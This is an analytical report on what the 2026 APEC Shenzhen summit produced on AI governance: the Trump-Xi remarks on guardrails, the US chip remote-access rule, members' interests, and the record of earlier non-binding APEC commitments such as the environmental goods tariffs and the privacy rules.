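Some reports described a more definite result from the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said that the two leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails. The claim comes from an NBC interview with Trump, whom BigGo quotes as saying "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and then "we didn't get into the definition".

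The phrase comes first-hand from Trump, but the headline overstates what he said. He described an opinion that he believed Xi shared, not a decision to establish anything, and he said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails.

Trump's exact words on NBC are a little uncertain. BigGo reports that he spoke of China's "limitless demand" for farm goods, while Ng quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite". BigGo's version of his APEC speech also differs from the English quotations elsewhere, so the site probably translated his words back into English from a report in another language.

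Neither government announced a new mechanism for AI on 19 November. According to Xinhua, the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, and AI could become part of the plan.

The United States and China had already announced, after the Washington summit, that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. According to News Made Clear, China expected the next exchange in their AI dialogue in November. This was progress compared with the May talks, which produced no signed agreement on AI guardrails, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

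An incident channel lets officials call each other when something goes wrong. It does not restrict what either country builds or sells, which is presumably why Trump could accept it two days after saying he expected no guardrails. APEC's policy dialogues on AI have the same advantage for him, because they commit governments only to talking.

### The chip rule

While officials were finishing the APEC documents, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips. The announcement came on Monday 16 November, two days before the summit began.

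Earlier American controls focused on the export of chips to China, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting chips abroad. Its engineers could, for example, train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) described the new rule as a move to limit several countries from offering Chinese companies this remote access. Experts told the Associated Press that the rule closed a significant loophole, which had given access to billions of dollars' worth of the most advanced Nvidia chips.

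Exporters need a licence for advanced AI chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders adopted the Outlook. It also affects APEC members other than China, because their data centre companies may have to choose between Chinese customers and easy access to American chips.

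China can still buy some American chips directly. Bessent said the most advanced chip it could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, but that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said cyberattackers were using.

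Chinese officials were restrained about the rule at the summit. At his press conference on 17 November, Chen Xu avoided attacking Washington directly. Xinhua's account of the meeting with Trump says Xi asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns, but it does not mention chips. Castillo and Kurtenbach call the controls a perennial sore point for Beijing, so the restraint probably reflected the occasion more than indifference.

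The rule shows how little the APEC text limited American policy. In paragraph 11 of the Outlook, the leaders support cooperation in science and technology without saying which kind. The United States could therefore accept that sentence on the day it tightened access to the main equipment for AI research, and China could accept it without conceding that the controls were legitimate.

### What the other members wanted

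The other 19 members had their own reasons to want a text. Most have not published what they asked for in the Shenzhen negotiations, but their national policies give some idea.

South Korea led the work on the AI Initiative in 2025. Its companies make many of the memory chips used in AI data centres, so they sell more when investment in AI grows. South Korea's own AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on companies that offer high-impact systems, but South Korea did not put similar duties into the Initiative.

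Japan has taken a lighter approach at home, with a 2025 AI law that promotes research and use and has no penalties for companies. But in 2023 it led the Group of Seven (a club of rich democracies) in drafting a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that calls for measures including testing before release. Japan was therefore willing to support more specific safety language in a smaller group without China.

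Singapore offers companies a voluntary toolkit for testing their AI systems, and in 2025 it published a list of AI safety research priorities that scientists from both China and the United States helped write. As a small trading economy, it has good reason to keep both countries in the same discussions. Indonesia's main concerns are investment and skills. In an August 2025 strategy document, its government proposed a state-backed fund to develop AI in the country. Singapore and Indonesia could both find something useful in APEC's language on training and infrastructure.

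Stronger rules had some support. Castillo and Kurtenbach report that Xi and other Asian leaders wanted AI to be fairly shared and regulated for financial stability, cybersecurity and equitable growth. The adopted wording is fairly generous on sharing, but it includes nothing on regulation that would satisfy these leaders if they wanted common rules.

Many members also had a reason to avoid a fight over the text. After the Gyeongju summit, Heo Yoon, a trade professor at Sogang University, told Reuters, "Few countries believe there can be a new trade order that excludes the US". Much the same is true of AI, where American companies supply many of the chips and models that other members use. China is also too large a trading partner for most of them to ignore, so a text that both countries could accept spared the other members from choosing between them.

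### Real interests or harmless wording?

The members may have agreed because they want many of the same things from AI, or because they chose wording general enough to constrain nobody. Some evidence supports each explanation, and both could be true.

The evidence for shared interests is strongest on adoption and skills. Trump and Xi both told the leaders that AI was mostly an opportunity, and according to Al Jazeera both had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development. International Monetary Fund head Kristalina Georgieva said world trade was growing by 4.6 percent, largely because of investment in AI, and told the leaders, "You snooze, you lose." Governments can want trained workers and a share of that growth even if they don't trust China or the United States.

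Members have also put some money into these interests. South Korea is funding the Asia-Pacific AI Center, and Xi promised $20 million and new institutions. This suggests that both governments see value in the projects, although hosts also want something to announce.

The United States and China also share an interest in curbing online fraud. In his meeting with Trump, Xi listed telecommunications and online fraud among the areas where cooperation between the two countries had already produced results. In July, APEC's digital ministers had used some of their firmest language about scams. The members agreed on this risk because scams were harming people in all their economies and no government gained from defending the criminals.

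The two countries' interests in data flows overlap only partly. American companies benefit when data moves easily between countries, and Xi urged members to improve such flows. But the leaders promised only to keep cooperating, which leaves China's restrictions on sending data abroad in place and does not settle the disagreement that members recorded in July.

Even on adoption, the two countries' interests overlap less than they seem to. The United States wants other members to adopt American AI, while China would prefer them to use Chinese models and equipment. Each can support a sentence about adoption in the hope that its own companies will benefit. The agreement therefore leaves them to compete later, when a hospital or ministry chooses a supplier.

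The events of 19 November support the second explanation. On that day, Trump rejected international regulation, his government's new chip rule took effect, and he accepted the APEC text. Accepting it did not require him to change his position on regulation or chips, or require Xi to give up the World AI Cooperation Organization or China's controls on data. It is hard to find a sentence about AI in the leaders' documents that would oblige either government to stop something it was doing.

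Trump's changes of mind are further evidence that the text required very little. Between September and November, he first favored leaving AI exactly as it was, then refused to work with Xi on governing it, and then said that they both wanted rules. His negotiators could not have supported a demanding text through all of these changes.

Still, the negotiators must have seen some risk in the wording, because China's proposed language on safe and trusted AI was removed. Supporters of the international rules that Trump opposes might have used a sentence about safe development to argue for them.

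The text's general wording also does not explain why it covers some subjects and not others. Members could have adopted an equally vague sentence about human control of AI, which Xi raised with Trump hours before Xinhua released the Outlook. The two governments may have preferred to handle the gravest risks between themselves, because they had the incident channel and would not have to satisfy other members. Trump's dislike of "globalist" regulation is consistent with that preference, although neither government has given it as its reason.

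The state of relations between the two governments also mattered. Their tariff truce ran until 10 January 2027, and they expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which the United States was hosting. An American veto in Shenzhen would have embarrassed Xi a month before Trump needed Chinese cooperation at his own summit. In Port Moresby in 2018, by contrast, the two countries were in a tariff war. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might want to start with "something relatively easy", meaning farm trade, not AI. APEC's negotiators seem to have taken a similar approach within AI by choosing easier topics, skills and adoption.

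The United States and China could probably both accept the text only because its wording was general. At least one of them would have objected to any sentence specific enough to affect chips, data restrictions or the release of advanced models. The members' shared interests explain fairly well why they wrote about adoption, skills and fraud, but explain much less about why these two countries could both accept the result.

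## What a non-binding APEC commitment leads to

After a summit, the leaders' documents return to the officials who drafted them. Nobody can enforce the commitments, so the results depend largely on whether a working group takes up the task and whether some government pays for it. APEC members have carried out some voluntary commitments fairly well and let others lapse.

### From a leaders' text to a work plan

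A working group usually acts on a leaders' text by adding it to its annual work plan. In the AI Initiative, APEC's leaders encouraged all the groups to do this "where appropriate" and to share information about their efforts with the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group. The health officials could hold a workshop on AI in hospitals or decide that nothing in the Initiative suits their plans.

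The Steering Group covers the Initiative only as part of a yearly report on the APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap, a broader plan for digital cooperation from 2017. Senior officials receive that report at their last meeting of the year, when they are also finishing the leaders' documents, so they probably give it little attention.

The Steering Group must also hold the AI policy dialogues that members agreed on in Chengdu. At such a dialogue, officials and invited experts give presentations and discuss them, usually for half a day or a day. The August dialogue in Dalian gives an idea of what to expect. Its core question, according to Tsinghua CISS, was "What concrete actions can APEC take?" The five guests included Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, and a vice-president of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. They discussed early warning of AI risks as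 well as growth and digital divides. Specialists can therefore still discuss safety, although the leaders left it out of their documents. The organisers wanted to produce "actionable policy recommendations" but list none in their account.

The Sub-Committee on Standards and Conformance encourages APEC members to base their national standards on international ones and to accept each other's tests. It leaves the writing of technical standards to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Under a 1998 telecommunications arrangement, a laboratory in one APEC economy can test a phone or router against another economy's rules. Each member decides whether to take part and whether to accept only test reports or full certificates as well. A similar arrangement for AI would first require members to agree on a test, which they have not done.

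A new host can also change what the groups work on. APEC's announcement of the Gyeongju Declaration (2025) listed Vietnam as host for 2027, Mexico for 2028 and Singapore for 2030, but no host for 2029. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, so it has officials who have worked on AI rules, but it does not have to continue China's projects.

The AI Initiative is partly protected from a change of host because its reviews continue until 2030, when Singapore will host. The Technology Statement has no final review, so if Vietnam and Mexico take little interest in it, the labour officials responsible for it could meet the reporting requirement by writing one paragraph a year.

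### Who pays, and what happens if a member does nothing

APEC has little money of its own. Members pay annual contributions, and some also make voluntary donations, which they can reserve for subjects they favour. The secretariat in Singapore, which EyeShenzhen puts at the bottom of the forum's five levels, manages project funds and helps the groups, but it cannot instruct governments.

An economy that wants to run a workshop or commission a study writes a proposal, finds co-sponsors among the other members and competes for funding. A successful project often receives about $100,000. Most of the money goes to workshops, training and research reports. A member can also pay for a project itself, which is easier to arrange because there is no competition for funding.

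The official in charge of a project reports to the secretariat when the project ends, and the working groups report to the senior officials. These reports mainly describe activities, such as how many people attended a course. It is much harder to show that a government changed a policy because of the course, and APEC has no inspectors who could check.

A member that does nothing about the AI Initiative breaks no rule, and the leaders promised to respect "flexible implementation approaches". It will have less to tell the others at the annual review. Another delegation could ask why it has done nothing, but a delegate whose own government has done little has few reasons to ask, and officials who will need each other's agreement on next year's text tend to avoid embarrassing one another.

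### Tariffs on 54 environmental goods

APEC made its best-known promise with numbers in Vladivostok, Russia, in September 2012. The leaders endorsed a list of 54 environmental goods and committed to cut their tariffs on them to 5 percent or less by the end of 2015. The list included solar panels, wind turbines, water filters and bamboo flooring. Some members were charging as much as 35 percent on some of these products.

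The promise was voluntary but specific. To keep it, each government had to compare its tariff on each listed product with the 5 percent limit and reduce any that were higher. This was harder for some products because some customs codes cover both green and ordinary goods. Bamboo flooring, for example, shared a code with other wooden flooring. A government could cut the tariff for the whole code or create a narrower category for the listed product. Members published plans for making the cuts.

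Most of the 21 members had complied by early 2016. In May, the trade ministers, meeting in Arequipa, Peru, congratulated the economies that had made the cuts and urged the others to do so as soon as possible. They did not name the late members or say how many there were. APEC could apply little more pressure than this mild public reminder.

The result is good for a non-binding promise, though it overstates how much governments changed. Hong Kong and Singapore already charged no tariffs on these goods, and other members already charged less than 5 percent on many of them. The leaders had promised to lower only applied tariffs, the ones governments actually charge. Each government's legal ceiling at the World Trade Organization did not change, so it could raise a tariff again, up to that ceiling, without breaking a treaty. Fourteen WTO members, including several APEC economies, began negotiating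 a binding agreement on environmental goods in 2014, using the APEC list as a starting point. Those talks stalled in December 2016 without an agreement.

### Privacy certificates for companies

APEC's leaders endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules in Honolulu in 2011. Under this system, a company can obtain a certificate showing that it protects the personal data it sends from one economy to another. The aim was to let members trust each other's companies without making their privacy laws identical.

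An economy first has to join and name an authority that can take action against companies that break their promises. An approved certifier then checks a company's privacy practices against 50 requirements. Companies join by choice, but once certified, they can face legal consequences for breaking their promises. Falsely claiming to be certified can also be illegal. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Vipvape, a maker of hand-held vaporizers, for doing so.

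The system grew slowly. The United States joined in 2012, followed by Mexico, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Chinese Taipei and, in 2020, the Philippines. That made nine of APEC's 21 members, and several of the nine had no certifier. IBM became the first certified company in 2013. Ten years after the leaders endorsed the system, only a few dozen companies had certificates, and most of them were American.

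Companies had little reason to apply. They had to pay for certification and still comply with the privacy law of every economy where they did business. Japan and Singapore accepted the certificate as a legal basis for sending data abroad, but most governments did not. China, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam never joined, so the certificate was of limited use in much of Asia.

In April 2022 seven of the nine participants announced a separate body, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which governments outside APEC could join. Australia and Mexico joined later, and Britain became an associate in 2023. The forum started issuing its own certificates in June 2025. The participants kept the system going but moved its development out of APEC, where any of the other 12 members, including China and Russia, could have blocked changes to it.

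The rules partly succeeded, since nine governments built a system that works and that others wanted to join. They did rather badly as an APEC commitment, because fewer than half the members took part and the participants eventually found it easier to continue outside APEC.

### Would the AI texts pass the same test?

The two cases differ mainly in how clearly members had defined what each government should do. The tariff commitment had a deadline, a finance or trade ministry could carry it out alone, and anyone could look up the new rates. The privacy rules had no membership target and no deadline. They also needed certifiers to set up a business and companies to buy the certificate, which governments could encourage but not easily bring about.

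The difficulty of carrying out each commitment also mattered. Many members had few tariffs to cut, and their own importers benefited from cheaper equipment, whereas joining the privacy system sometimes meant changing the law. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from clear wording and how much from ease of implementation, but the AI texts can be compared with them on both points.

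| Commitment | What would count as keeping it | Deadline | Who has to act | Result or prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental goods (2012) | Tariffs of 5 percent or less on 54 products | End of 2015 | Each government | Most members complied around the deadline, others were late |
| Privacy rules (2011) | Membership; certified companies | None | Governments, certifiers and companies | Nine members; a few dozen companies after ten years |
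| AI readiness reviews (2025) | A review of any kind | None for the reviews themselves | Governments that choose to | Likely in some economies, in different forms |
| AI policy dialogues (July 2026) | A meeting | None | Digital Economy Steering Group | Very likely |
| Facilitating data flows for AI (July 2026) | Not defined | None | Each government | Little change where governments disagree |
| Investment in digital infrastructure (November 2026) | Not defined | None | Each government | Almost impossible to fail |

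The dialogues will probably take place because they require few resources and members have said who should hold them. But members can fully keep their promises on dialogues and investment without making any AI system safer.

Fairly small changes could make the readiness reviews more useful. If members agreed on a common list of questions and a date for publishing the answers, outsiders could see which governments had done a review and compare the results. A question on how a government checks AI systems before using them in hospitals or schools would extend the reviews to safety. The leaders did not ask for these changes, but the Steering Group could suggest them without reopening the Initiative.

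A smaller group of members could also go further than the rest, as nine economies did on privacy. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, recommended much the same approach to the leaders in Shenzhen, urging flexible deals where full consensus was missing (Yew, 2026, *Lack of consensus should not be excuse for inaction, says PM Wong*, The Straits Times). A few members could, for example, agree to accept each other's tests of medical AI. But as with the privacy rules, the members whose participation would matter most may stay out.

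### AI projects already announced

The projects announced so far, such as South Korea's Asia-Pacific AI Center, each depend mostly on one government. The $20 million that Xi promised in Shenzhen is for APEC cooperation in general, not only for AI. The whole sum would pay for roughly 200 projects of about $100,000 each, such as workshops, but would hardly be enough to build one small data centre.

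In July, China also announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to Xinhua's *In Shenzhen, a glimpse into the future of Asia-Pacific AI cooperation* (2026). The places are not only for APEC members. More than 130 countries usually count as developing, so dividing the 1,000 places a year evenly would give each country seven or eight. That could still help a small government if its ministries have no AI specialists. It is unclear whether the courses will cover safety.

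The planned centre for cross-border data flows in Qianhai, a business district of Shenzhen, is the most ambitious of the Chinese projects. Zhang Jingjia, an associate researcher at the APEC Study Center of Nankai University in Tianjin, thinks it could address a real problem. In China Daily's *APEC role in AI cooperation draws praise* (2026), she said the main obstacle to moving data around the region was "incompatible rules", not technology, and that companies paid too much to comply with all of them. Small firms would gain most if the centre reduced those costs.

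Her diagnosis is convincing, but the privacy rules were also meant to reduce those costs. A centre in Shenzhen can explain the rules to companies and help officials compare them, but it cannot change another member's law or China's own limits on sending data abroad. The nine governments in the privacy system also have their own certificate to promote, and they may not want a Chinese centre to become the main place for discussing data transfers.

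China has also arranged for the release of a collection of case studies on the use of digital technology and AI in the region. China Daily describes it as one of the efforts to turn agreed principles into practices that others can copy. The collection will probably cost little and, if it includes some failures, be useful to officials who want to know what has worked elsewhere.

| Project | Who is behind it | Announced scale | Link to AI safety |
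|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific AI Center | South Korea | No budget in the leaders' text | None specified |
| APEC cooperation funding | China | $20 million | Not reserved for AI |
| AI training and seminars | China | 5,000 places over five years | None specified |
| Data-flow centre in Qianhai | China | No budget announced with the plan | Indirect, through data rules |
| AI policy dialogues | Digital Economy Steering Group | Meetings, number not set | Possible as a topic |

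China's other AI plans partly serve its companies. In September, Shenzhen released an action plan that, according to Xinhua, calls for cooperation on computing equipment, AI products and industry standards with Southeast Asia and with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Hu Zhenyu of the China Development Institute, a Shenzhen think tank, told Xinhua that the city's AI industry was moving from selling single products abroad to offering the capabilities of whole industrial chains. These efforts could bring cheaper AI to poorer APEC members, but they are also ordinary export promotion and would have continued without an APEC text.

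### What analysts made of the summit

Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, thought the summit had "more pomp and circumstance than substance". In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (2026), he described China as a superb host but wrote that a meeting between Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, attracted most of the attention and achieved little. He expects competition over advanced technology to continue despite better relations between Washington and Beijing. His discussion of AI covered chips and espionage but not the Technology Statement, which may be a sign that the statement received little notice.

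Gurjit Singh, a former Indian ambassador to Indonesia and to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, reached a similar conclusion. He thought China had hosted well "without emerging as APEC's undisputed visionary leader", and that the meeting with Putin had partly drawn attention away from APEC's own work. He noted that China claimed 50 outcomes from its year as host.

Other widely quoted criticism concerned the meeting between Trump and Xi rather than APEC's documents, so it offers little evidence of whether APEC members will act on AI. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne, Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said the talks had achieved Xi's goal to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the United States had gained nothing strategically.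 Rogers Pay of the Beijing consultancy Trivium China was more positive and called the outcome a significant step in view of the American elections and the scandal at Nvidia.

Supporters of China's year as APEC host argue that APEC turns general agreement into practical cooperation, and many said so before the leaders met. Kang Hogu, who directs the Sino-Korea Economy/Society Institute in Daegu, South Korea, told China Daily in September that the follow-up to the Chengdu Ministerial Statement "marks a shift from vision to action". Zhang made the stronger argument that APEC was one of the few places where the leading AI economies and poorer ones could talk within the same framework, and that it concentrated on spreading the benefits instead of only aligning regulations.

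Kang's claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the ministers in Chengdu mainly encouraged each other to act. He was also talking to a Chinese state newspaper that was collecting praise for the host. Zhang's point is more convincing. A workshop where an official from Papua New Guinea can question engineers from South Korea or the United States has some value even if nobody signs anything, and the Group of Seven cannot offer one. But she was describing an opportunity, and it will take years of reviews to find out how well members used it.

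APEC's secretariat has been fairly careful on this point. Its executive director, Eduardo Pedrosa, told the forum in Chengdu that the AI Initiative gave economies "a practical framework to share expertise", according to APEC. A month later in Dalian, he said the year's work "must now translate into outcomes", APEC reported. He has an obvious interest in defending the forum, but he still described the outcomes as yet to come.

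Wong (2026) reported in *China highlights nearly 50 economic, trade outcomes reached with APEC members*, for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, that China's vice commerce minister, Li Chenggang, had counted close to 50 concrete outcomes on trade and the economy since the start of the year. Li gave that figure on 16 November, before the leaders had adopted anything. Such a count can give a workshop the same weight as a tariff cut, so it does not resolve Zhu's complaint about substance.

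Chinese analysts also pointed to Xi's meetings with individual leaders on 20 November, the day after the summit. They argued in *APEC events set stage for continued bilateral engagements* (2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, that such talks turn shared goals into action. Xi and Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, announced negotiations on an economic partnership, and Xi called for closer cooperation on AI, among other subjects. Yang Xiyu, a senior research fellow at the foreign ministry's China Institute of International Studies, cited cooperation with Indonesia in areas ranging from minerals to the use of AI in industry.

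A deal between China and Indonesia could well have more effect than an APEC statement, because two governments can agree on a budget, a project and a date without asking 19 others. But APEC would deserve little credit beyond providing the occasion, because China and Indonesia already had close economic ties and nothing in the Outlook or the Technology Statement required them to negotiate. Such deals also do not give the other members a common approach to safe AI, since each government can ask China, the United States or any other supplier for different terms.
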